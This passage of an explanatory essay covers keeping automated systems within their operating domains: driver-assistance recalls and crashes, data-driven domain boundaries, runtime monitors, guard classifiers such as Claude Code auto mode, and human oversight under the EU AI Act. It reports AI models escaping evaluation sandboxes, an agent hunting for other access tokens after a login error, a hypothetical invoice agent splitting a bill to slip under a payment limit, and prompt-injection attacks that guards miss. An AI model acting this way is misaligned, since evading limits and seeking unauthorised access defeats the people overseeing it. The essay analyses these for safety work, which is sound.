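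By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled vehicles (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That month Tesla stopped including Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, in new Model 3 and Model Y cars, as InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reported. Removing it did not settle the dispute over limits. The California DMV's complaint was about marketing, as it had found the name "Autopilot" misleading in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Existing owners keep the feature, and it remains standard on new cars in Europe, according to AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026).

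By contrast, Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only in "Blue Zones", which are mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 mph. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praised this geofence because it does not rely on drivers to comply. But the geofence applies only to hands-free driving. With hands on the wheel, drivers can use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph, a speed the board called clearly excessive.

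The United States still has no federal guidelines for how carmakers should design Level 2 systems. In letters of 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Setting any of these limits requires knowing where the boundary should be. Experts can often give a range for each variable without being able to describe how the variables interact. An aircraft's safe landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the domain from recorded conditions instead.

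They treat each recorded condition that belongs in the domain as an anchor point. A new condition x gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor xᵢ. With one scale s for each variable, the score is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × the sum over all variables of ((x − xᵢ)/s)²).

The scores combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ),

and x counts as inside if α(x) reaches a threshold.

Suppose a robotaxi has only two anchors, 30 mph in 4 mm of rain per hour and 20 mph in 8 mm, with scales of 5 mph and 2 mm and a threshold of 0.5. Driving at 30 mph in 5 mm of rain scores 0.88 against the first anchor and 0.04 against the second. The combined score is 0.89, so this is inside the operating domain. Driving at 30 mph in 8 mm of rain scores 0.14 against each anchor. The combined score is 0.25, so this is outside the domain. Two separate rules, "at most 30 mph" and "at most 8 mm", would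 have allowed it, even though the car has never driven that fast in rain that heavy.

Engineers decide what share of good conditions they are willing to reject, then set the threshold using recorded conditions that they held back. This controls the false alarm rate. Protection against misses is weaker because it covers only conditions that someone has recorded as outside the domain. The method shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until all of those conditions score below a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't ensure that dangerous conditions nobody has recorded will also score below it.

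Christensen and colleagues avoid using a neural network as the detector because it would need its own training, safety case and, as they point out, operational design domain (ODD). Their method always produces the same boundary from the same data, so an inspector can reproduce it. They tested the method on synthetic problems and an aviation case. But it cannot set a limit on a variable that nobody logged, such as water depth.

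### Dangers that no condition covers

One crash in the safety board's report on Ford shows the trouble with unmeasured conditions. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode drove at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia and hit a stationary car, pushing it into another. The drivers of both other cars died. The road was in a Blue Zone, and its curves and narrowed lanes were still within BlueCruise's limits. The geofence worked as designed and correctly classified the car as inside the Blue Zone.

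The obvious fix is to add the missing condition. The car's map listed the normal speed limit of 55 mph, and the board thought the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs. But BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, and even that feature let them set a speed up to 20 mph above it. The board called both deficiencies and recommended that Ford set speed tolerances to suit what the system can handle and how complex the road is. Tighter tolerances would be an improvement, but the recommendation came two years after the crash, and fixed limits tend to be added this way, in response to individual accidents.

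Some conditions also change too quickly for a simple map. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, which the regulator opened in October 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed school-zone speed limits when those limits are in force. Whether or not the allegation is true, a limit for such a street has to account for the time of day or the state of a flashing sign.

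Engineers can often measure only a proxy. The hypothetical robotaxi's rainfall condition would allow it onto a flooded road an hour after the storm had passed. Its engineers could add a limit on total rain over the past six hours. That limit would keep the car out of some floods, but it would also close many streets that had drained, and it would not keep the car out of a flood caused by a burst water main.

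Competence exits are even harder to catch. The invoice with the backdated discount meets every condition the company wrote. The company could ban all invoices with discounts, but the agent may handle most of those correctly. A fixed limit can still reduce the damage without detecting the error. If the agent may only draft payments, the company loses no money on a wrong amount unless the clerk approves it.

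### A missing limit raises no alarm

An untested network block looks the same whether it is working or missing. If the agent never tries to connect, neither case produces an alert. If the agent does try and the block is missing, the connection succeeds, possibly without an alert. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, an outside tester's environment had an open internet connection by mistake. Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the environment's configuration.

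Defenders of fixed limits can reply that this is a failure to check, and that checking takes little effort. Anthropic's August practices require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Checking every time matters because testers run these evaluations many thousands of times. If each of 5,000 runs independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting with an open connection, an average of five will do so, and checking only the first run would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

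Confirming that one outside address is unreachable does not prove that every route is closed. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. People closely supervise the test, which runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox, and they instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. This makes use of the model's skill at finding holes, but the model could leave one out of its report in order to use it later. The second sandbox and the supervisors provide some protection against that.

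Even a correctly configured limit can have an unknown flaw. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox by exploiting such a flaw. In response, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added monitoring that can intervene during a run. It also reviewed transcripts of its own recent evaluations and found configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a breach of systems outside the sandbox. So the errors were not confined to one outside tester, and other layers of protection or luck had kept them from doing harm.

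### Rules that leave out the purpose

A fixed limit applies to actions regardless of the reason for them. Suppose the company's software blocks any payment above $5,000. The agent receives a bill for $9,000 and drafts two payments of $4,500. Both pass, although the rule was meant to have a person handle large bills. The company could cap the daily total for each supplier instead, but this would also block payments to a supplier who sends two ordinary invoices on the same day.

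The same gap appears in security tests, where the assigned task is to attack a computer. A rule can allow attacks on one address and block all others, but it cannot make permission depend on whether the target belongs to the exercise. In one of the July incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic's reply is to put the purpose into words as well, with every prompt stating what is in and out of scope, including the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Testers should phrase these boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection is left open by mistake, but the claim becomes false, and a model that believes it may conclude that the real websites it reaches are part of a simulation.

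Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved. If the target is offline, an agent rewarded for persistence will often look for another way to finish, and that may take it out of scope. Checking beforehand removes one reason for the agent to leave its domain, so the limits are less likely to have to stop it.

These are sensible practices, but Anthropic gave no figures for how much each one reduces exits, and its explanation of the July incidents was still preliminary. Written scope also lacks the main advantage of a fixed limit, because it works only if the model reads the instruction correctly and follows it. It is best used to supplement the network block.

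Some tests cannot block internet access completely because the task requires it. For those, Anthropic plans to work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its declared scope. That requires something that can judge each action as it happens.

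## The case for separate classifiers that check inputs and actions

The invoice agent could get round a $5,000 payment limit by splitting a $9,000 bill in two. A clerk who looked at both draft payments would probably notice the trick, but might struggle to write a rule that caught it without blocking honest suppliers. The clerk could more easily label a few thousand past payments as ordinary or evasive, and an engineer could train a guard classifier on them.

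The best reason to use a classifier is that people can recognise many boundaries they cannot state. Nobody can precisely define "a medical question" or "a more destructive command than the user wanted", but people mostly agree on examples, so a classifier can learn from those. A separate model also does not necessarily share the agent's errors. By step 40, a long record of the agent's own reasoning affects what it does next, and its training may have rewarded it for finishing. A guard classifier can check step 41 without that history.

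### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts, by what they check, the programs that monitor a machine-learning system while it runs.

Operating-condition monitors compare the surroundings with the operational design domain (ODD), usually by applying written rules to readings from other sensors. They are a form of fixed limit. Out-of-distribution monitors check whether an input resembles the model's training data, without using the model itself. A model's scope is the set of inputs for which it gives correct outputs, and out-of-model-scope monitors check the model's activations or outputs for signs of error.

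Many detectors presented as out-of-distribution monitors actually read the model's activations. Dario and colleagues reclassify these as out-of-model-scope detectors, because unusual activations could mean either that the input is unusual or that the model has processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

Operating-condition monitors detect when a system has left its intended operating conditions, and out-of-model-scope monitors try to detect when it has left its area of competence. An unfamiliar input can be a sign of either. The scheme doesn't cover systems that exceed their authority, because a model that only interprets images has no permissions to exceed. Agents can exceed their permissions, so they need a classifier that reads their actions.

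### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on a system that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land. Its ODD is mainly a cone of approach that runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and at most 4 degrees to either side, with set ranges for the angle of descent and the tilt of the aircraft. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the data contained no weather readings, so the operating-condition monitor checked only the cone.

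The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. Their out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected any image with a value more extreme than those of nearly all the training images. For the out-of-model-scope monitor, they recorded the numbers in the detector's last layer before the output each time it correctly found a runway in a training image. They grouped these numbers and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejected any new detection whose numbers fell outside every box.

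The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the detector got 20.2% of the images wrong.

Each monitor then received three scores, each a share of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects.

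| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors removed almost half the errors. This was nearly the sum of what each removed separately, so they were mostly catching different errors. But they also rejected about 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly.

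Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected about 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better than chance. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22% for each of the others and 20% for a random choice. This comparison somewhat undervalues the operating-condition monitor, which has to enforce the approved conditions whether or not the detector works outside them. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

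They then corrupted the images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, at three strengths each. Under medium noise, the detector got 60% of the images wrong. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about one error in sixteen, probably because the noise disturbed the same internal numbers that the monitor uses. This supports keeping a monitor separate from the system it checks.

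Under medium "frosted" blur, however, the detector got 38.6% of images wrong, and the separate out-of-distribution monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. This was presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measured.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Checking each property separately misses unusual combinations. A common alternative is to compute a single distance from the training data that accounts for how the properties usually vary together. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested six monitors, including one that uses such a score, the Mahalanobis distance.

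Suppose the company's past invoices have 10 lines and total $1,000 on average, with standard deviations of 4 lines and $400. Longer invoices tend to be larger, with a correlation r of 0.9. An engineer expresses a new invoice as z₁ and z₂, the number of standard deviations by which its length and its total differ from the average. The distance d is then given by

d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

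An invoice with 18 lines and a total of $1,800 is two standard deviations above average in both number of lines and total, and its distance is about 2.1. An invoice with 18 lines and a total of $200 is two standard deviations above average in number of lines but two below in total, and its distance is about 8.9.

To set the threshold, the engineer computes the distance for ordinary invoices that were not used to calculate the averages and picks the value that 99% of those distances fall below. If both properties follow a bell curve, the threshold is about 3.0. The detector accepts the $1,800 invoice and rejects the $200 one. In practice the properties are often hundreds of numbers from inside a neural network, but the steps are the same.

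The method needs no examples of the system leaving its domain, which is useful because a company may have none. Without such examples, the threshold can set only the false alarm rate, and only for inputs like past ones. The miss rate depends on which kinds of out-of-distribution data arrive, because a detector that catches one kind can easily miss another. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists novel inputs, random noise, gradual drift and deliberate attacks as such data.

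### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot on a clinical research platform that should answer only questions about the software. A user asks it which treatment to choose. Even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms, so the chatbot needs to detect that the question is out of scope.

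*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) describes how earlier researchers found that a classifier's output probabilities helped reveal unfamiliar inputs, and how others then added outside data to the training as examples of outliers.

The easiest way to keep a modern language model within its scope is to write the scope into its instructions and let it refuse everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by giving 20 open-weight models instructions for 21 jobs and asking them thousands of exam questions unrelated to those jobs. They also had another model rewrite each question so that it looked relevant to the job.

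On average, the models refused 88% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plain questions and 29% of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of the legitimate ones. Extra prompts that pointed the models back to their instructions or to the core of the question helped substantially, so some of the failures came from models not applying a scope they could recognise. Newer models may well do better.

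These results show why a company might want a separate check, but not that one would work, since a classifier that reads the same disguised question could make the same mistake. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses only in-domain data to build a gate that rejects or reroutes other requests. The paper warns that false rejections may affect some topics or groups of users more than others.

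### Guards that read text

Llama Guard, a widely used family of text classifiers from Meta, labels a user's message or a model's reply safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one version flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the attacks and blocked 10% of harmless cases.

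*AgentTrust* (2026) suggests that this is because Llama Guard classifies content. Its verdict on a command that deletes everything on a computer therefore depends on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible.

A guard can also do much worse on new data of the kind it was built for. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one guard's accuracy was 57 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public benchmarks. More recent guards seem to lose less. In one test in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a guard had an F1 score of 78 out of 100 on the data set it had trained on, and 73 and 69 on two others. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning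 Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) took guards trained on the same data and compared them on data sets new to them. Its own guard did best in five of six comparisons.

*UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard (600 million parameters) to handle new formats, such as logs of an agent's actions, and found it competitive with much larger models. But the paper does not claim that the guard is robust to entirely new safety domains, tools or policies. A guard also has an intended domain, and an event that takes an agent outside its domain may put the guard outside its own.

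Updating the main model can have the same effect on a guard that reads its activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a guard as damaged if, with the threshold unchanged, an update at least doubles its false alarm rate or cuts it by at least half. Engineers therefore need to recheck the threshold after every update.

### Guards that read actions

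Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides whether each risky action may run, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Actions that only read files run without this check, as do edits inside the project, which the programmer can review and reverse. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

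The classifier is itself a Claude model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Without the user's messages, the classifier blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

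This design suits authority exits because the classifier, like a fixed limit, can block an action whatever the agent's reason for it. In one case from Anthropic's records, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the invoice agent found the clerk's password.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a trial in which the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%. Software blogger Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through.

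Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it against some of those attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had no access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on a familiar benchmark, though the attacks were synthetic.

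### One real alarm in a hundred

In the earlier example, with one exit in every 1,000 actions, about one alarm in twelve was real. That share falls quickly as exits become rarer. Suppose one request in 10,000 is outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of exits and has a 1% false alarm rate. It will raise about 101 alarms per 10,000 requests, and about one of them will be real.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are exits, s the share of exits caught and q the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

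sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

For at least half the alarms to be real, s/q must be at least (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, calculates that this minimum is 99 at a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it is 9,999, so a detector that catches 95% of exits can raise at most about one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary requests.

Test results can understate this problem, because test sets usually contain many more exits than real use. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue actions with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. The test set had a rogue rate of 8.1%, so about 60% of the alarms were real. At a rogue rate of one in 10,000, the same judge would raise about 590 false alarms for each real one.

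AUROC, the most common summary of a detector's quality, doesn't reflect any of this. It measures how well a score ranks exits above ordinary cases, from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for perfect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that it stays the same however rare exits become. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, if attacks are more common there. Auto mode does something similar by letting harmless kinds of action skip the classifier.

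A detector that raises almost no alarms may be failing to notice when the system leaves its operating domain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked customer-transaction agents in production and caught only about a fifth of the types of defect. If a checker catches 20% of defects, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of conversations, the true defect rate is 50%, but if it flags none, the true rate could be almost anything.

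### What a second stage adds and costs

A second stage can re-examine alarms before anyone has to act on them. In auto mode, the first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews that action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of overreach, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, because it allowed some actions that the first had correctly blocked.

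The second stage dismissed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the real ones. Suppose it did equally well in the base-rate example. Among a million requests with 100 exits, the first stage would catch 95 exits and raise about 10,000 false alarms. After the second stage, about 84 exits and 470 false alarms would remain. About one alarm in seven would then be real, but the system would miss 11 more exits. Adding the second stage is a good choice if an exit means an off-topic answer, but it could be a terrible one if an exit means a deleted database.

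Review also takes time. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), a check against written rules took 0.1 milliseconds, while a language model's check took about 800 milliseconds. At the model's speed, reviewing all 10,000 requests would take more than two hours of computing, while reviewing only the 101 alarms would take about 80 seconds. The paper's system, however, sends its model most of the actions that the rules allow, rather than those they block. This catches more exits but adds false alarms and delays ordinary work.

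### Strange but harmless, ordinary but wrong

A model may still handle an unfamiliar input well. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs step by step, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at the second level of brightness and 55% at the third. It is hard to say at which level the photographs became unfamiliar, but a detector that rejected all those at the second level would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

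They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which always identified images from outside the original data, across 27 data sets and two kinds of network. The detector still missed the network's errors on familiar images. When the outside images showed objects that the network had no label for, every answer about them was wrong, and the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors. When the outside images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

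A distance score would likewise pass the invoice with the backdated discount, which looks ordinary.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, not by how many strange inputs it catches. They also recommend building the monitor only from training examples that the model gets right. For one monitor, this slightly raised the share of errors caught, from 75% to 77%.

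Other information can help people interpret an alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older people, a rival's sale or a fault in the data. The campaign would be harmless, the sale would require retraining the model, and the fault would need repair. The visit numbers alone don't distinguish these causes, but the marketing calendar and error logs might.

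Harmful actions can also look ordinary. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it might remove only temporary files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

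To measure this, they built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With no approval step, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 63% under auto mode, which ran here on an OpenAI model. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 18%, but it blocked 62% of the safe twins.

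Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send. A language model then compares this record with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the safe twins. The isolated run added about half a second to each command that went ahead. The method cannot undo effects outside the copy, and a malicious tool could behave well until it detected that it was no longer being tested.

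### Close to the boundary

Classifiers have the most trouble with actions that the user only partly authorised. When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history, which the user had never mentioned.

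*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness with 128 scenarios based on routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how precise the instruction was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, a miss rate of 81%. More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier because auto mode allows actions of that kind automatically. Among those that did, the miss rate was still 70%.

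These scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% miss rate doesn't apply to everyday work, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But an agent is likely to overstep in such situations because it has to guess what the instruction means. Other departures from the operating domain become visible only over several steps. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 268 cases that its action guard had missed, and in 47 of them the risk had built up from step to step. Better wording can't solve all of these problems, and when the instruction is truly unclear, the agent should probably ask the user.

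### Do two models fail together?

Suppose an agent misreads one discount clause in ten, and a guard misses one bad payment in ten. If the errors are independent, one payment in 100 is wrong and gets through. If the guard tends to misread the same clauses and misses half of the agent's errors, that rises to five in 100.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models share many errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that models' errors may become less independent as models improve. When one model graded another, it tended to mark shared mistakes as correct.

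The study covered exam questions and ratings of job applicants, not guard classifiers, but it weakens the claim that a second model judges independently just because it is a different model. Giving a guard different evidence is a more reliable way to make it independent. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the guard, and Caper adds a record of what the command did. In Wu and colleagues' tests, that record cut false blocks from 62% to 1% with the same approver model.

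### Guards that people switch off

Operators may stop using a guard that blocks too much legitimate work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this effect in agents that control robots. Without a guard, an agent completed 62% of safe tasks. With one guard that read the text of its plans, it completed 45%, because the guard raised false alarms on 27% of the tasks. Adding the robot's camera image reduced false alarms to 18% and raised completion to 51%, but weakened the guard against real attacks.

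Programmers already avoid checks that interrupt them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Those checks were requests for human approval, but a classifier that stopped work as often would probably be bypassed too, and would then detect nothing.

Defenders reply that a block doesn't have to end the task. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block, so a false alarm usually means just one more attempt. But an agent still pursuing the forbidden action also gets another attempt, so auto mode goes back to requiring a person's approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

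## The case for human supervisors

When auto mode returns a decision to the programmer, the programmer may be worse than the classifier at interpreting the blocked command, but they know what they wanted, which the classifier can only estimate.

Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to "pay Hansen what we owe", and the company owes money to two suppliers called Hansen. A guard classifier can estimate which one the manager meant, but only the manager can confirm it. If the manager answers "both", paying both is inside the domain from then on. People's intentions define the intended operating domain, so when its boundary is unclear, someone with authority over the task has to decide where it lies.

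Drawing a boundary can also involve a trade-off. After the April flood in San Antonio, Waymo's staff had to decide when to keep cars off a road. No sensor reading could settle that, because the decision depended on how many cancelled rides they would accept to keep one car out of deep water.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company can demand an explanation from the manager, and the unpaid supplier can sue the company, but neither can do much to the agent. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) explains that German law makes a "technical supervisor" responsible for a driverless vehicle's compliance with traffic law, but does not require the supervisor to monitor its driving permanently.

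These are good reasons to give people the final say about the boundary, but they don't make people good at noticing when a system has crossed it. A person can be responsible for a crossing they had no chance to see.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

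The oversight requirement covers some domain exits, because oversight has to reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of normal use. A provider that can predict how customers will use its system outside its intended purpose therefore has to plan for that use.

Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this provision and describes how responsibility is divided unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that deploy it. Awareness does not ensure attention, since a driver who knows about automation bias can still look at a phone.

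Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, no maximum response time and no limit on how many systems one person may watch. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it does, however, require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the law entered into force on 27 July. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article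 14*. The European Commission had found that national authorities were behind in their preparations and that technical standards for high-risk systems were missing. Even in 2028, Article 14 probably won't cover the invoice agent, and the EU regulates robotaxis mainly through its vehicle rules.

### Four roles and what each person sees

"Human oversight" can mean at least four different jobs.

| Role | Example | What the person sees | When |
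|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Driver of a Level 2 car | The road and the dashboard | Throughout the trip |
| Takeover on request | Driver of a Level 3 car | The road, after an alert | When the system asks |
| Approval of single actions | Programmer using a coding agent | One proposed command | Before the action |
| Review of records | Auditor reading an agent's logs | A full run, for a sample of runs | Afterwards |

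A driver who waits for a takeover request depends on the car to detect that it has left its operating domain. Supervisors who monitor continuously and auditors can, in principle, catch exits the system missed. An approver can stop an action before it does harm but sees actions one at a time, so a $9,000 bill that the agent has split in two looks like two ordinary payments.

Cho's 2020 thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, used accident reports to identify three ways drivers fail to recognize that a car is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). Some drivers cannot observe the condition that puts the car outside its ODD. Others could observe it but don't, and telling drivers to pay attention addresses only this problem. Still others don't know where the ODD ends, so they may clearly see an intersection ahead without recognizing that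 it is outside the ODD.

### Watching a system that usually works

Research on loss of vigilance is old. According to Koopman's essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the finding that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks dates from about 1950. The studies that the NTSB cites on people's poor monitoring of automation are mostly from 1993 to 2001. The problem gets worse as the automation gets better. In Koopman's example, hardly any driver will be ready to brake at the thousandth stop sign if the car has stopped at the previous 999, whereas a car that missed half the signs would keep its driver alert.

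A better system can therefore produce worse results. Suppose a car misses 1 stop sign in 100 and its wary driver catches 95% of the misses. Over 10,000 signs, the car misses 100 and runs 5. An improved car misses 1 in 1,000, but its driver has relaxed and catches 20% of the misses. Over the same 10,000 signs, it misses 10 and runs 8. These numbers are invented, but they show that engineers can't assume the driver's catch rate will stay the same after an upgrade.

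In one of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise that the NTSB investigated, the driver spent most of the last five seconds before impact looking away from the road. His Ford, in hands-free mode, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a San Antonio motorway on 24 February 2024, killing the Honda's driver. In those five seconds, the car covered about 167 metres. The Ford's driver looked at the infotainment screen three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each, and between and after these looks he glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A driver ahead of him had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

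The Ford's camera tracked the driver's eyes, but each brief glance at the road reset its timer, so it classified him as attentive even though he had spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

In the Philadelphia crash eight days later, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the final five seconds. An image showed an object in her hand at the top of the steering wheel, probably a phone. Investigators had another driver hold a phone in that position in the same model of car, and the system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired and speeding, so the phone was only one likely cause.

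Two crashes can't show how common such behaviour is, but the NTSB also cites road studies in which drivers spent more time on other activities and took longer glances away from the road with Level 2 automation on than when driving manually. In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. These systems all divide the work between driver and car in the same way, so such a large difference suggests that a company's choices affect how well its customers supervise.

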